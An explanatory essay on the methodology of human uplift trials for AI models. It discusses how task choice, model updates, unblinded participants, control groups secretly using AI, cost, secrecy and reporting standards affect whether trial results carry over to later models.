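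## Can a trial's result outlast the model it tested?

A developer can run a benchmark on a new model overnight. To repeat a trial, researchers have to recruit new participants, and the developer may replace the model before they publish. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. One of its researchers, writing for METR (2026), counted four frontier models that companies launched during the trial.

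Benchmarks can change too. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company updated its version of a virology benchmark. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one they scored 0.55 and 0.59, so their order reversed. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful. It could run both versions on both models to see how much the update mattered, but nobody can rerun a trial that way with the same 153 people, who have already spent eight weeks learning to grow cells.

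Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about what makes trials of AI access hard to run and interpret. The interviews covered 16 studies, which had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Seven of the studies looked at least partly at how much a model could help someone do serious harm. The practitioners described nine challenges involving the tasks, the people, the separation between treatment and control, and the use of the results. Only one of the practitioners worked for an AI company, so problems specific to company trials may be missing.

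### Tasks that stand in for real ones

Researchers can't study everything a person might do with a model, so they choose a task and a way to score it. One practitioner designing a cybersecurity trial worried that the mock computer systems were too unlike real ones for the result to matter. Another pointed out that even if AI doesn't help people cause harm by one route, it may help them by another that nobody tested.

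McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, also interviewed people who run these trials. Many were very doubtful about tasks where participants only write a plan, although these are easier to organise than laboratory work. Laboratory tasks also leave things out. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so participants could succeed without showing that they could set up a laboratory or carry out a project from start to finish.

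The choice of task also affects how long a trial stays useful. If nearly everyone with AI completes the task, a better model can't raise the score much, and a later trial will need a harder task, which makes its results difficult to compare with the first trial's. Practitioners recommended scoring the steps within a task as well as the final result, which lets researchers compare performance even when almost everyone fails or almost everyone succeeds.

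### The right people, with the right skill

Researchers who study misuse can't recruit terrorists, so they recruit students or scientists and hope the differences don't matter much. Professionals can be hard to recruit too. One practitioner wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time cost too much. McCaslin and colleagues add that some organisations test their own employees, who may be better with technology than the people the trial is supposed to represent.

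Participants also differ in how well they use AI. Everyone in the biology trial took the same four-hour course, but some people in the AI group hardly used the models, while others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with them. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the mistake. Those who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but people who were struggling may have asked for more help, so this doesn't show that skill is unimportant.

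Skill with AI changes over time, so one trial can seem to answer two different questions. A practitioner complained that people confuse how well users do with a model now with how well they will do after a few years of practice. Suppose a trial gives these invented scores:

| | After one day | After three months' practice |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 48 |
| With AI | 45 | 63 |
| Gain | 5 | 15 |

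An employer deciding whether to buy the model for next week's project needs the 5-point gain. A developer about to publish a model's weights needs something closer to the 15-point gain, because anyone could then keep the model and run it indefinitely. The group without AI also has to practise for three months. Otherwise the researchers would compare 63 with 40 and attribute to the AI 8 points that came from practising the task.

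Most trials are too short to measure the second gain directly. Recruiting people who already use AI well is cheaper than running a longer trial, but they may differ from beginners in other ways. Anthropic has instead paired biologists with experts in using language models. This should give a better idea of what a skilled user could get from the model, although it doesn't show how long an ordinary user would take to reach that level.

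### When the treatment changes

Paskov and colleagues rated each challenge by how much it arises from properties particular to language models. The only one to receive the highest rating was that the model can change during the trial without the researchers knowing.

A drug company can make and store all the pills for a trial in advance. A commercial language model usually runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can change the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters or its tools while keeping the same name. The practitioner designing the cybersecurity trial had already seen this. The public models would at first run code and install software, but the researchers later saw "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" and could no longer get the earlier version.

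Suppose AI raises scores by 10 points before an update and by 4 points after it, and half the participants finish before the update. If people with and without AI take part at the same rate throughout, the comparison is still fair, but it gives an average gain of 7 points, which is wrong for both versions. If only some of the people with AI get the update, or they get it at different times, the researchers may mistake a difference between versions for a difference between people.

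Publicly announced updates can cause this problem too. When people asked Claude Fable 5 about biology, the system sometimes switched to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these switches by about 85%. If 20% of a trial's questions had triggered a switch before the update (an invented figure), about 3% would have done so afterwards. A biology trial that ran through August 2026 with ordinary access to Fable 5 would have tested two quite different treatments.

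Researchers sometimes deliberately change the treatment during a trial. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 on day 28 of their 39-day trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the control group remained fair. But the trial measured the effect of access to a changing set of models, so it can't show how much GPT-5 alone would have helped.

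### Why participants can't be blind

In a drug trial, the control group can take a pill that looks like the real one. Nobody has an equivalent for a chatbot, because participants have to talk to it and decide what to do with its answers. Without one, expectations can affect the result, since people may try harder if they expect AI to help them or put in less effort if they expect it to do the work.

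In the biology trial, these expectations shifted between the second and eighth weeks. People without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, which is some evidence that knowing which group they were in didn't greatly change how hard they tried.

Researchers have reason to remove the effect of expectations if they want to know what a model can contribute, but not if they want to know what will happen when a company gives it to its staff, because the staff will have expectations too. Either way, expectations make a trial's results harder to apply later. The same model might help people less in a later trial if they had heard more about its mistakes and stopped checking with it.

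Participants can be blind to which chatbot they have if the chatbots look and behave enough alike. Comparing two models is therefore cleaner than comparing a model with no AI, but it can't show whether people are better off with AI than without it.

### Control groups that use AI anyway

A drug trial's control group usually can't get hold of the drug. People in an AI trial's control group can often open a chatbot on their phones. If a share c of them secretly use AI and benefit as much as the treatment group, then:

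measured difference = true effect × (1 − c)

If AI adds 10 points and 20% of the control group secretly uses it, the measured difference is 10 × 0.8 = 8 points. If half the control group uses it, the difference falls to 5. Detecting a smaller difference also takes more participants. The number required grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − c)², where c is the share of the control group that uses AI, so a trial with 20% secret use needs about 56% more participants to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

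Researchers who know c can divide by 1 − c to recover the 10 points. But if only half of the secret users admit it, the corrected figure will be 8 / 0.9, or about 8.9. If researchers instead remove the people who admit it, and those people turned to AI because they were struggling, the remaining control group will be unusually able and the AI will seem less useful than it is.

To prevent secret AI use, Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops that blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, as well as email and messaging. The two groups worked in separate spaces. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group (5%) said they had occasionally used AI, in at most a quarter of sessions. Even if those four had received the full benefit of AI, a 10-point effect would have shrunk only to about 9.5 points, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The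 5% figure depends on people admitting that they broke the rules.

It is much harder to control what people do at home. When Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop using AI for two weeks, 19% of those who completed the final survey had broken the rules at least once. Large bonuses make participants try as hard as someone with a real goal would, but they can also give the control group a reason to cheat.

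AI can also affect the control group indirectly. In a classroom or office, people with AI may pass on what they have learned to those without it. McCaslin and colleagues point out a related problem in laboratories, where one person can contaminate shared equipment and ruin someone else's samples.

Researchers must also decide what help the control group gets. Some trials allow basic internet search, while others provide a human expert or different software. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview measures the benefit relative to the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. This keeps the baseline fixed, but that baseline is becoming difficult to recreate because search engines now include AI answers and return some pages written by AI. Giving the control group today's ordinary search engine would be more realistic and would probably reduce the measured benefit of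 a chatbot.

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large total gain. If five successive models each add 3 points, no single gain may look alarming, but together they add 15. One practitioner called this a "boiling frog" problem. Trials that inform safety decisions should therefore report the gain over a fixed starting point, even if they also report the gain over current tools.

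### Ethics review, cost and secrecy

Unlike a benchmark, a trial can put participants at risk. An ethics board had to approve Hong and colleagues' plan before they could start, as well as every amendment to it. Participants gave informed consent, took safety training and could leave without losing pay for the time they had worked. A separate board, with experts in biosecurity and national security, assessed the risk of publishing the results and authorised publication. These protections seem necessary for work with human cells and viruses, but they make a trial slower to set up and to change when a new model appears.

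The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR's author argues that this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because two leading biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build. The harder part was finding people who could run the trial, which took four staff more than a year. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but the author says models now beat most of them within months, so developers have to keep paying for new ones.

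The author also says that adding another model is straightforward once a study has its participants. That is true if everyone in the AI group can use all the models. But to measure each model's effect separately, researchers need a group for each one. If Hong and colleagues had split the 77 people in their AI group between two models, each model would have had only 38 or 39 people.

Readers often learn little about the trials companies run. Of the 16 studies Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely ever to be published because of security or commercial concerns. One practitioner said it was often impossible to tell from a company's report whether participants had a day or a week. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, with such a trial. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two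 days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

STREAM, the standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, is meant to improve this kind of reporting. Its 28 criteria cover chemical and biological benchmarks, but the first version doesn't fully cover trials with people. Under the provisional advice for those trials in an appendix, companies should explain how they chose the task, how they recruited participants and how they define terms such as "novice". They should state how large an effect the trial could detect and what they did to stop the control group from using AI. They should also describe participants' experience with AI, any training they received, and the models, safeguards and tools they had.

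Some of these details could help someone cause harm. For its main criteria, STREAM recommends that companies leave out sensitive information but show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. This is a sensible compromise, because readers who can't check the details themselves don't have to rely entirely on the company.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 shows why the advice is needed. It reports that the model provided "significant uplift" in a trial comparing seven chemists who used it with three who had only the internet. The chemistry results don't include either group's score. With groups that small, even if every chemist with the model had beaten every chemist without it, a standard two-sided rank test would have given a p-value of 0.017. That would be suggestive evidence at best under the stricter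 threshold that the 2026 trial guidelines recommend for new claims.

### What the proposed remedies would fix

The practitioners suggested several remedies, and Paskov and colleagues matched them to the challenges. They didn't test any of them.

Providers could solve the problem of updates with fixed model snapshots, guaranteeing that participants use the same version, filters and tools until the trial ends. Anthropic already does something like this for its own trials, which use a saved version of the model with safeguards removed. Outside researchers usually depend on the provider's cooperation, unless they run an open model on their own computers.

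A snapshot of a model can become outdated even though it doesn't change. Because trials take so long, Anthropic runs them on an earlier version than the one it releases. For Mythos Preview, it compared the two versions' automated scores and concluded that they had similar dangerous capabilities. For Mythos 5, it didn't directly compare the version used in the trials with the final model, but expected them to be broadly similar. So even when a company first publishes a trial's result, the result may come from a slightly different model than the one it released.

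In a shared task library, several organisations would develop tasks together, check them with experts and reuse them. This would make tasks more realistic and results easier to compare. No such library seems to be in general use for trials, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* comes close. Its tasks came from eight benchmarks, so another team could give the same questions to new participants with a newer model. Ten people without a science background worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience did the longer computer tasks, usually one each.

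Developers may train models on published questions, deliberately or not, so a library of reusable tasks would need to keep some of them private. The library would be much easier to build for questions on a screen than for laboratory work, where every team needs the same equipment.

If researchers agreed on standard control groups, it would be clear what each trial compares AI with. For example, everyone studying office work might use one control group with ordinary software and another with an AI-free search engine. This would require little beyond researchers' agreement, but there is no sign yet of a common convention. Participants could still secretly break the rules, so practitioners suggested monitoring them, separating the groups, and offering an "amnesty" after the trial in which people could admit to using AI without losing money.

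Staggered rollouts, in which a company gives some users a new tool before others, would help with recruitment. The participants would be real users doing their own work, and companies often have to introduce tools in stages anyway. One practitioner considered them underused. Education researchers already use quasi-experiments, but the practitioners described no established arrangement for sharing AI rollouts with outside researchers.

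The comparison would have selection bias if the company started with its most eager customers. It also ends when everyone has access, so a month-long rollout can't measure what happens after a year.

One proposal from METR is to run trials on a regular schedule, perhaps twice a year, instead of for every release. Researchers would use each trial to check the benchmarks that developers rely on between trials. If a trial revealed an unexpected danger, the developer could tighten the model's safeguards, but only if it still controlled the model. A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so a trial six months later would come too late.

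Anthropic's September 2026 system card similarly says the company may omit trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its view of the risk. That is reasonable if the company can tell which models those are. If it uses automated scores to decide, it assumes that those scores predict how much a model helps people. The medical-advice trial by Bean and colleagues gives a good reason to check that assumption.

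### Repeating one trial across models

Repeating the same trial with several generations of models is the most direct way to find out whether its results carry over. Anthropic came close to doing this with a task in which biologists with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol for producing a virus. Graders counted how many of 18 critical failures each protocol contained, so lower scores are better.

| Model | People with the model | Days available | Average critical failures |
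|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |

People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, but this doesn't show that the newer model was less helpful. Everyone had 16 hours to work, but those with Opus 4.5 could spread them over an extra day. And with groups of only 10 and 12 people, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 describe other human exercises, so the series ended as it was becoming useful.

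One of those other exercises has also run twice. Biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. With Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams as a group scored slightly higher than the three others, though the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Both results fit the idea that AI can make up for missing expertise, but five or six teams are too few to rule out a real advantage for specialists. Every team had AI, so the exercise can't measure how much AI contributed to their success.

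In Merali's experiment with 13 models, the participants all came from the same pool and did the same tasks, so people's growing skill with AI can't explain the differences between models. The quality of their work hardly depended on which model they had, but the time they took fell by about 8% for each year of model progress. If both patterns continue, a trial's measured gain in quality should last for some time, but after two years people would need about 15% less time than they did in the trial (1 − 0.92²).

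It is uncertain whether these patterns will continue. In Merali's earlier trial with translators, quality did improve with more training compute. In the later trial, AI raised people's earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.34 a minute on tasks that required outside software. Agents that can operate such software may have changed the $0.34 figure most.

A trial that compares generations directly also needs fewer people than two separate trials. Suppose the gain from AI is 0.4 standard deviations. With 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, researchers need 98 people per group to detect it. To find out whether the gain has fallen to 0.2 with a new model, they could run two trials, each with its own control group. Because each gain has its own margin of error, this would require 784 people in each of the four groups, or 3,136 in all. If they tested both models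 in one trial, they could compare the two AI groups directly with 392 people per group, or 1,176 in all with a control group of the same size.

Researchers could also keep one old model in every new trial. These invented scores show what that would add:

| | First trial | Second trial, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 45 |
| Model A | 50 | 58 |
| Model B | not yet released | 63 |

Model A's gain rises from 10 points in the first trial to 13 in the second, where Model B's gain is 18. Model B therefore accounts for 5 of the 8 points added since the first trial, and the other 3 come from changes in the participants, such as more practice with AI. Without Model A in the second trial, the researchers might credit Model B with all 8. This design would answer both of the questions that trials tend to mix together, but it requires providers to keep old model snapshots available.

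The best evidence that a trial's result applies to later models would be a successful prediction. Researchers could use earlier trials to forecast the gain from the next model, publish the forecast before recruiting anyone, and see whether the result fell within the predicted range. They would also need enough participants to detect a wrong forecast. The main obstacle may be finding people willing to work without AI, as METR found when it tried to repeat its trial with software developers.

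Some parts of a trial may last longer than its main result. Before the biology trial, experts disagreed about how often novices would succeed without AI, and METR's author considers the answer one of the trial's most useful findings. A new model doesn't change the control group's completion rate of 6.6%. Researchers planning the next trial can use that rate to choose the number of participants, as long as they recruit similar people and can still give them internet access without AI.
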